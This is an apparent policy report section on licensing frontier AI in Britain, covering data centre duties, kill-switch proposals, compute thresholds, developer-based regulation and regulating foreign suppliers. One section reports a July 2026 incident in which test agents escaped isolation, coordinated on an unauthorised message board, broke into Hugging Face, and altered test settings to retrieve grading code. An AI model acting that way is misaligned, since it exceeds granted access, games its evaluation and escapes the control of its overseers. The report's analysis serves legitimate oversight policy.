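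The duties concern the data centre's service. If hackers cut off the cooling at Keld's centre in Slough and the machines failed, Keld would probably have to report it, but it would not have to report that Sorrel had helped a fraudster. Westminster Brief records that the government justified the duties in the Lords by pointing to the patient records and financial systems that data centres hold. People who depend on those systems want the data centre to keep running, whereas a regulator worried about Sorrel might sometimes want to switch the centre off.

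*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government tabled a separate AI clause in October 2026 that would cover developers anywhere in the world. The clause would not turn the data centre duties into a licence.

### The proposal for an emergency shutdown

Some MPs and peers tried to use the same Bill to create a power to switch data centres off. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the first version in the spring of 2026. ControlAI backed it, and so did 11 other MPs, including a former Conservative science minister, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

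Under Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), ministers could make regulations that allowed the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre "used or deployed". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised important computer systems.
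- An AI system that a data centre used or deployed has caused the problem or contributed to it.
- The problem poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Operators of data centres used for AI would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. A company that ignored these requirements would commit an offence, and officials could then close the premises or turn the systems off themselves. The company could go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. The Secretary of State would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

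This is an emergency power rather than a licence, because a company could open a data centre and run any model until something went wrong. It is also harder to use than ONR's power to shut down a nuclear plant, which does not depend on tests like these.

The amendment has a gap in the situation ControlAI most wanted it to cover. Computer Weekly reported that Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the amendment would help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But an AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to organisations that provide essential services. A model a company was still training in secret would not usually meet that test, so the Secretary of State apparently could not order a shutdown even if the model had begun to attack British computers. Parliament could fix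 this by adding models in training or internal use to the definition.

The Bill went to the Lords without Sobel's clause, but Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power there in early September. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" that would stop a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure. He wanted ministers to use it only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

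The government rejected the call for a kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*. A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly thinks that cutting off access in Britain would do little to protect people from the superintelligent systems he expects American companies to build.

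### When the model runs in Britain

The government's reason is weakest for a model that runs on British computers. Suppose a criminal has stolen a copy of Sorrel, rented chips from Keld in Slough and used the model to attack British hospitals. An order to Keld would stop that attack. Other copies of Sorrel would still run in Virginia and Ireland, but they would not be attacking the hospitals. The criminal might also lose any passwords, stolen files and connections to the hospitals' computers that existed only on the machines in Slough. The criminal could start again elsewhere, but the hospitals would have gained some time.

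If the dangerous system were Bluestem's own service, shutting Keld's building would achieve less. Large online services commonly have spare computers elsewhere, so Bluestem's software might send British users' questions to Ireland within minutes. The minister would need Bluestem to turn off the other copies too. Bluestem might well agree in a real emergency, but the order to Keld would not require it to.

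ONR's power to close a British reactor is useful even though French reactors keep running. The comparison with data centres is imperfect, because a French reactor does not take over the danger when a British one closes, whereas a copy of Sorrel in Ireland could carry on with the same work. The government therefore has a point about models that their owners can quickly move, but this is a poor argument against having the power to stop an attack that is coming from a data centre in Slough.

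A better objection is that shutting down Keld's whole building could cause the disruption that the power is meant to prevent, because the building might also hold patient records or run a bank's payments. Sobel's clause would instead let the minister order the shutdown of a single AI system. Keld would then have to know which machines were running that system, which could be hard if they belonged to its customers. This is a good reason to require exercises in advance, whatever form the power takes.

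### When the model runs abroad

If Sorrel runs only in Virginia and Ireland, closing data centres in Britain does not affect it. Sobel's clause applies according to whether people in Britain can use the system, but it does not clearly empower the Secretary of State to give orders to a data centre abroad. A British court would probably presume that it does not. The minister would have to stop people in Britain from accessing the model.

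Whether blocking British users helped would depend on who was using Sorrel. If criminals abroad were using it to attack a British hospital, the block would not stop them, and it could take a useful tool away from the hospital's security staff. The government is right about this case. But suppose a British electricity company had let Sorrel control some of its equipment, and the model began making dangerous changes. Cutting the company off would end that danger, even though people in other countries could still use Sorrel.

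The government evidently accepts this, because it had already proposed a power that could do it. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), dated a week before the refusal, includes government amendments on "vendor-related directions". These would let the Secretary of State order certain organisations that matter to the economy or daily life to stop using a supplier's goods or services if their use could threaten national security. The power would apply whether the supplier was established in the UK or provided the service from abroad.

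This power is narrower than the one Clement-Jones wanted, because it would apply to the electricity company and not to Bluestem or its other British customers. But it rests on the idea that stopping the use of something in Britain can make Britain safer, even if it remains available elsewhere. Clement-Jones had claimed only that a British switch could protect British infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's reason is a reply to a different claim, that the switch could stop dangerous AI everywhere.

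Other critics worried that foreigners can already switch off services Britain depends on. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers solve "half the problem" and that Britain should rely less on foreign technology companies. Civo would gain business if it did, but Britain does depend on them. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told MPs in June that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market between them, citing the competition regulator (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). A British licence for data centres would therefore apply largely to American companies. It could still work, because inspectors could inspect those companies' buildings in Britain.

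### An American rule about distant users

The United States has begun to regulate data centres based on who uses them from abroad. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had got round earlier chip export limits by renting Nvidia chips in other countries.

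The rule shows that a law about equipment in a building can affect a developer thousands of miles away. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Britain could write a similar rule for its own data centres. Keld might need permission to rent out enough chips for a large training run, and the regulator could refuse until the developer produced a safety case. That would go further than the customer checks in ControlAI's compute licence, and it would work even if the developer had no staff or offices in Britain. Keld would have to watch for customers who split a large order between several companies to hide it.

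But a developer that Britain turned away could rent chips in Ireland instead. The American government can make that harder because the most advanced AI chips are largely American designs, and it controls their export even after they have reached another country. Britain has no comparable control over the chips in other countries' data centres. Keld may even need an American licence to rent the chips in its own building to a Chinese company.

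## Could a licence attach to the model, the training run or the developer?

Because developers can rent data centres abroad, Parliament might prefer a licence that attaches to the model, its training run or its developer. Lawmakers in the United States and China have drafted rules that concern all three.

### What counts as a frontier model

A developer would normally hold the licence for its model and would need it before doing whatever the law controlled, such as releasing the model to the public. A developer could avoid needing a licence by keeping its model just outside the legal definition, so the definition has to be hard to evade.

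The amount of computation used in training is the easiest thing to define. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) explains that President Biden's 2023 order on AI set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations and required companies to report on models above it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10^26 as an example threshold in a white paper a few months before the order.

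Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and a regulator can check it afterwards. But compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for its risks. As methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less compute, so it may fall below the threshold. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 floating-point operations, and lets officials add models below it.

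A law can also define frontier models by what they can do. Biden's order had a second, broader definition, which covered large general-purpose models that were very good at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to become so. These tasks included making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

If the law defined licensable models by their capabilities, somebody would have to test a model before knowing whether it needed a licence. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, warns that developers might avoid investigating dangerous properties if finding one brought them under the law.

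Cost is a third possible test, and its effect depends heavily on how a drafter combines it with the others, as California's SB 1047 shows. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it was likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many. The second condition would have covered efficient future models. After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance test. The final version required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, so more models would have fallen outside it as computing became cheaper. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

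### When a changed model becomes a new one

Developers change their models all the time, so a licence for a particular model is of little use unless it is clear which changes would make it a different model. ONR handles a similar problem with reactors by requiring the licensee to classify modifications by their importance for safety. American drafters have tried to write some of this classification into law.

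The final version of SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, instead adds the computation from the original training run to the computation the developer uses for fine-tuning. It separately defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new risk assessment necessary.

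Suppose Bluestem trained Sorrel with slightly more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of well over $100 million. The two bills would treat later changes roughly as follows:

| What happens | SB 1047, final version | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Bluestem lightly retrains Sorrel and replaces the weights overnight | No new model | Unclear, because the definition concerns how a model is deployed |
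| Bluestem publishes Sorrel's weights | No new model | A substantial modification, if it calls for a new risk assessment |
| Tarn, the bank, spends a few thousand pounds fine-tuning a copy | No new model | Arguably a frontier model, because the original run counts |
| Another company spends $40 million and 4 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning a copy | A new covered model | A frontier model |
| A rival trains a small model on Sorrel's answers | Not covered | Not covered, unless the small model's own training passes 10^26 |

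The treatment of Tarn looks like a mistake. A bank that adjusts how a chatbot greets its customers has not built a frontier model in any useful sense, although this bill's heaviest duties would not apply to a company that spends so little on AI. SB 1047 avoids the problem with a separate threshold for fine-tuning, but cheap adaptations can matter too, since someone could strip out Sorrel's safeguards for far less than $10 million.

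The rival's small model falls outside both bills because only the student's training compute counts. Adding the teacher's compute would be hard to justify if the rival had used only 1,000 of Sorrel's answers, and the rival might not admit to using them. A capability test would work better here because it does not depend on how the student learned.

An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, had the same difficulty. It would have required developers to publish a report whenever they deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act leaves the details to an official in the Commerce Department, who would have 180 days to write criteria for what is "substantial". That seems sensible, because an official can revise the criteria as developers change their methods, while Congress would have to pass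 another law.

### Weights that cross a border

China's draft export controls treat a model as something a company can send abroad, like a machine tool. The draft, published on 16 October 2026, lists 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' access to it through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

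A Chinese company would therefore need permission to install a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre, but not to answer Malaysian users' questions from computers in Shanghai. The exporter's duty arises when it transfers the model abroad, so the company can avoid it by keeping the weights in China. This is a reasonable place to draw the line for a government that wants to stop foreigners from copying or modifying a model, because remote users never receive the weights.

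The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, which the government could not recall. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until China adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

A British version of the export control would apply if Bluestem trained Sorrel in Slough and wanted to copy it to Virginia. But export controls are most useful to a country that already has the weights, and Britain mostly uses models trained in other countries. If Parliament controlled imports of weights instead, Tarn would need permission to install Sorrel in its own data centre. The woman in Leeds who uses Sorrel through her browser would not need permission, because she imports only its answers.

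### Permission before the training run

A licence for a training run would apply before there was any model to export or release. The developer would need permission for any run that it expected to exceed a set amount of computation, and would hold the licence even if it rented the chips. ControlAI's proposed training licence works this way.

Anderljung and colleagues made an early argument for regulating models before release. They gave three reasons: a model's capabilities are hard to predict, it is hard to make a released model behave safely, and models can spread quickly once somebody publishes or steals them. They proposed safety standards for developers, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and ways to make developers comply. One of the stronger ways was to require a licence to develop or deploy frontier models.

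The safety case for a training run would have to be preliminary, like the one ONR accepts when it grants a site licence. Bluestem could still explain how it would protect the weights, when it would pause to test the partly trained model, and which results would make it stop. A regulator could put a hold point after each quarter of the planned computation.

The harder problem is measuring the run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number, such as a weight) and each token (a piece of text about as long as a short word). Suppose Bluestem plans Sorrel 3, with 500 billion parameters, and wants to train it on 30 trillion tokens:

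6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

Suppose Bluestem uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, just below a threshold of 10^26. It then uses another 1.8 × 10^25 on post-training, about 17% of the new total of 1.08 × 10^26. Whether it needed a licence depends on whether the law counts post-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that industry observers put post-training's usual share at 10% to 20%, and that many expected it to grow. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

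The training total does not include the computation a model uses to answer questions. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so Sorrel 3 would use about 10^12 operations for each token it produced, or 5 × 10^14 for a quick answer of 500 tokens. If Bluestem let the model reason for 50,000 tokens before answering, the model would use 100 times as much computation and might solve a problem it could not solve in 500, but the training total would be the same.

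In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

They list other things that are hard to count:

- A developer uses one model to write training material for another. Does the computation that produced the material count?
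- A run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy. Does the repeated part count twice?
- A model keeps learning while customers use it. Does everything it does then count as training?
- A covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a powerful model below the threshold. Does the new model need a licence because of where its design came from?

Lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but a developer would then arrange its work around the answers. It might plan a run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay just under a threshold, or use hundreds of small models together instead of one large one. A regulator would have to audit training records to detect this, and the training might take place abroad, for example in Texas.

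The threshold also needs to be adjustable in both directions. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but could not lower it. Raising it makes sense if ordinary models become so large that the law covers hundreds of harmless ones. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with 10^25 operations, the department would need Congress to change the law.

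Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today. A regulator can therefore still use a compute threshold to choose which runs to examine first, but it is a poor way to decide that every smaller run is safe.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the company instead. In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They stress that the figure is illustrative. In 2025 they thought five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

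Their main reason is that a developer can be dangerous in ways that have little to do with any particular model. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a valuable training method. Two of its models might also be riskier together than apart. For example, a highly capable agent might lack secret information about biological weapons that a weaker model has. A regulator that assessed the two separately could miss the danger of letting them work together.

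They compare developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so much of American financial law regulates the institution. Nothing a drug's manufacturer does after the drug leaves the factory usually makes it more dangerous, so the law can concentrate on each drug. A served AI model is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on filters, monitoring and updates that the developer controls every day.

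A rule about companies also makes it matter less what counts as a new model. Bluestem could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or serving. It would report sooner if it made a decision likely to increase the risk substantially, whether it called the result Sorrel 3 or an improvement to Sorrel 2.

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Bluestem, for example, could set up three and have each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could deal with this, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and because there are few enough frontier developers that the split would be easy to spot. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates.

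A more serious objection is that dangerous models may become cheaper to build. If a small company could build one for $20 million, a threshold of $1 billion would not cover it. Nor would it cover a student who downloaded Sorrel 2 or a thief who stole the weights, since neither would have spent anything on development. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the largest developers would not be enough if dangerous models became cheap, and say of the remaining risks that "we do not have any very good answer". They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because the most advanced models would bring risks that cheaper ones did not. This is a fair reply, but it makes regulating the company only one part of a scheme and leaves open who would deal with everyone else.

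### A big company and a suitable one

Under the Carnegie proposal, the law would cover Bluestem because it spends a lot, however well or badly it is run. Nuclear law also regulates the company, but Marram Power, the hypothetical reactor company, has to persuade ONR that it is fit to run a reactor before it can have a licence. Condition 36 then requires it to maintain adequate money and staff, and to control any reorganisation that could affect safety.

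Passing this test does not make Marram an approved nuclear operator in general. It would need a second licence to build on a second site, and ONR would examine the new site and plant. The nuclear licence therefore depends on judgements about both the company and what it wants to do and where.

An AI licence could copy that combination. Bluestem would first show that it could protect its weights, test its models properly and stop a run when its own staff found a problem. It would then need separate permission for each large training run or important release. With only a company licence to withdraw, the regulator might be unable to stop one dangerous model without also stopping safe services that hospitals and banks used. ONR avoids this problem on nuclear sites because it can order one plant to shut down and leave the licence in force.

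Parliament would also have to decide which company in a group to license. Google DeepMind's London company would hardly be the "controlling mind" that ONR expects a licensee to be if executives in California decided what it trained and when Google released it. Counting affiliates together helps a regulator find the big groups, but it does not show who inside a group can stop a training run or a release.

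### A licence for each stage

Drafters could license more than one object. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, describes how separate licences could cover the data centre, the development of a model and its deployment. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where it let others train frontier models. OpenAI would need a development licence to train a model in one of them, and then a deployment licence to offer it to customers.

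Each licence could have its own conditions. The data centre might have to use secure hardware. The developer might have to test the model at regular intervals during training and limit which employees could reach the weights. After release, the developer might have to watch for dangerous uses and report new problems. Smith expects many models to reveal unknown capabilities even after careful testing, so he thinks the regulator's work should continue after it grants the deployment licence.

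He also mentions two simpler designs. A developer could get a single licence before training began and keep to its conditions through training and deployment. Or it could need a licence only for deployment, but have to show in its application how it had trained the model. The second design has some appeal for a country where little training takes place, because the regulator could ask about past training in Texas when Bluestem wanted to release Sorrel. But by then it would be too late to prevent an accident during training. Smith's example is a poorly protected data centre from which another country steals a model before its release.

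Separate licences can leave gaps in responsibility between the companies that hold them. If somebody stole Sorrel from Keld's data centre in Slough, Keld and Bluestem might argue over whether Bluestem's passwords or Keld's locks were to blame. Nuclear law avoids much of this argument by making the site licensee liable for nearly everything, and offshore law generally makes one duty holder submit the safety case. An AI law with three licences would need to specify who was responsible for the weights at each moment.

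### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test, rather than stealing the answers.

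On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change test settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state sued in November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

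No customer had to use the agents for any of this to happen. If OpenAI had needed a licence only to release a model, it could have run the same test without one. Even a licence to sell the model would not have controlled how the company tested it, unless the regulator had attached conditions on testing.

The incident quickly led to proposals in Congress. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the Senate asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

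Checking a model before internal use is better than waiting until release, but it might not have prevented this break-in, because the agents escaped during a test. A regulator would also need some control over testing. For example, it could require the developer to keep test computers off the internet, limit the number of agents and have someone ready to stop them.

Nuclear licensing already covers this kind of work. Condition 22 applies to experiments as well as modifications, and the licence is in force long before the operator sells any electricity from the reactor. Tests can be dangerous in that industry too. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded during one in 1986. A licence for the training run or the developer could also be in force before anyone tested the finished model, so either would have a clear advantage over a licence for release.

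### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what they regulate and when.

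| Proposal | What it mainly regulates | When the checks happen | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The model, through a licence | Before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, with duties that depend on its models' training compute and its size | At intervals and around deployment | Introduced in the House in July, since revised |
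| SAFE AI Act | The developer and its models | Before internal use and before release | Discussion draft |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the nearest of the three to a British permissioning regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff's announcement, excerpted by Targeted News Service, calls the bill part of a major AI safety package. If approval is required only for release, the regime would have the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

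Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

The July version combines a test for the model with tests for the company. Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish reports about its models and report serious incidents, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains. The company's size then determines what else it must do:

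- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Independent verification organisations also assess whether it is controlling those risks adequately.

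This version would license the verification organisations. They would have to show the Commerce Department that they were independent of the AI industry and had good enough methods, and they could lose their licences if models they had verified proved too dangerous. Developers would have duties but would not need a licence. Assuming that the model was above the compute threshold, the bill would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control such as the July break-in, but only after it had happened.

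The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

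The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grew or on the resources it put into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. These powers concern how a company works, so they would fit awkwardly in a licence for one model.

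None of the three is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and it has just one Republican backer. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bills that it has not passed.

Congress would find any of these licences easier to enforce than Parliament would, because Bluestem is an American company with staff, offices and computers in the United States. American evaluators could work in its buildings and see a model before anyone outside the company used it. If Parliament copied the SAFE AI Act word for word, it would still need a way to make Bluestem admit British evaluators.

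## Could a licence attach to supplying a model in Britain from abroad?

Parliament could require a licence for supplying a frontier model to people in Britain, wherever the developer trains or runs it. Bluestem, the American developer, would then need a British regulator's permission before its model Sorrel could answer the woman in Leeds, even if Sorrel ran on a computer in Ireland.

Britain already licenses foreign suppliers of online gambling. Since 2014, a company that offers remote gambling to people in Great Britain has needed a licence from the Gambling Commission, even if all its equipment is abroad. Before that, a bookmaker in Gibraltar could take British bets without one. A company with no equipment in Britain commits an offence by operating without a licence only if it knows, or should know, that people are using its service in Great Britain or are likely to.

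Many foreign bookmakers applied for licences because they wanted to keep their British customers. But some unlicensed foreign sites still take British bets, and the Gambling Commission has few ways to punish a company with no staff or money in Britain.

### When British law applies abroad

Parliament can make laws about things that happen anywhere. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings gave the example of a British law against smoking in the streets of Paris. The French police would ignore it, but a British court would have to apply it to a Parisian smoker who later visited London.

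British courts presume that a statute does not apply to foreigners' conduct abroad unless its wording or purpose shows otherwise, because Parliament rarely intends it to. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company. Officials handed the parent company's top lawyer a notice demanding documents while she was in London for a meeting. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the notice could not compel the parent to produce documents it held in the United States. The notice was issued under the Criminal Justice Act 1987, which did not mention foreign companies' documents abroad, and the court saw no good reason to interpret the Act as covering them.

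An AI regulator could have the same problem if Parliament gave it a general power to "require documents" and Bluestem kept its test results in Texas. Parliament can avoid this by saying the power covers companies and documents abroad, and by specifying which link with Britain brings a company under the law.

Even then, the law may be hard to enforce. A British court can order the seizure of money in a London bank account, but it needs an American court's help to seize money in Dallas. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's criminal penalties, and often its regulatory fines too. Governments sometimes also protect their companies from foreign regulators. In Britain, for example, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid British businesses to obey certain foreign measures that damage the country's trading interests.

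### Online services with British users

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to protect their users from illegal content, and children from some legal but harmful content. It covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, including those run from abroad, if they have links with the UK. A service has such links if it meets any one of these tests:

- It has a significant number of users in the UK.
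- The UK is one of its target markets.
- People in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

Sorrel would easily meet the first two tests if they applied to AI models. The third could cover a model that only a few people in Britain used, for example if it was unusually good at designing weapons. But it would be a poor test of who needs a licence. A developer has to know before launch whether it needs permission, and it might not learn that its model was so dangerous until people had started using it. Parliament could use the first two tests for the licence and let the regulator order other developers to apply for one.

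As passed in 2023, the Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots, such as those that search several websites or let users share what the chatbot produces. It does not require a company to get Ofcom's approval before opening a service. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it.

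Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American message board, shows the limits of fining a foreign company. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, plus £100 for each day of delay, up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. The company had already sued Ofcom in an American federal court, arguing that the British demands violated its constitutional rights. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it more than £500,000 for further breaches, including a lack of age checks.

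Several file-sharing services instead blocked British users after Ofcom began investigating them. That protects people in Britain as long as they don't get round the block, but the companies can carry on as before elsewhere.

### Data about people in Britain

UK data protection law applies to a company with no establishment in Britain if the company handles personal data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the UK, whether or not they pay, or with monitoring what people do there.

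The second test does not require British customers. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Its customers, mainly police forces and other government agencies, upload a picture of someone to find other pictures of them. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete its data on UK residents, although the company had already stopped offering the service to British organisations.

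Clearview appealed. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed with the Commissioner that the company's work was related to monitoring people in Britain. But it cancelled the fine because it thought work done for foreign police and security agencies fell outside the law. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that a private company does not escape UK data protection law just because its customers are foreign governments, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules.

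Three years of litigation had settled that the law applied to Clearview, but not whether it owed any money. Regulators elsewhere have had similar difficulty. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview 30.5 million euros in 2024, it said that earlier fines from other European authorities had not changed the company's behaviour, and that it was looking into whether it could hold the directors personally responsible.

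Whether an AI law applies could also depend on where the affected people are. If criminals abroad used Sorrel to attack a British hospital, such a law could apply to Bluestem even if Bluestem had no British customers. This might work for liability after an attack, but a licence on this basis would be unmanageable, because almost any capable model anywhere could be used to harm someone in Britain. A licence for supply should probably cover developers that serve British users or sell to British businesses, and leave attacks from abroad to other laws.

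### The European Union's rules for models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. A company can do this by selling access over the internet or by publishing the weights, so Bluestem would be covered if it offered Sorrel to customers in France while running it only in Virginia.

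The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

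A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places the model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the Commission why. Providers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

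Bluestem has to do the work and notify the Commission, but these duties are not a licence, because it does not need the Commission's approval before it releases Sorrel. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can require Bluestem to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also evaluate the model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

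These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Law | What links a foreign company to the law | Does it need permission first? |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling Act 2005 | It knows, or should know, that people in Great Britain use its service or are likely to | Yes |
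| Online Safety Act 2023 | Its service has many UK users, targets the UK or poses a serious risk there | No |
| UK data protection law | It offers goods or services to people in the UK, or its work relates to monitoring them | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for models | It places a general-purpose model on the EU market | No |

A British AI licence could combine the permission in gambling law with the EU's definition of supply. That definition covers a situation rare in gambling, where the developer and the user may never deal with each other. Suppose a German company builds a homework app on Sorrel and sells it to British schools. If the law applied only to whoever sells to the schools, the German company would need the licence, although it might know very little about how Bluestem trained or tested the model. Parliament could instead require Bluestem to hold a licence for the model, and require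 the German company to check that Bluestem had one.

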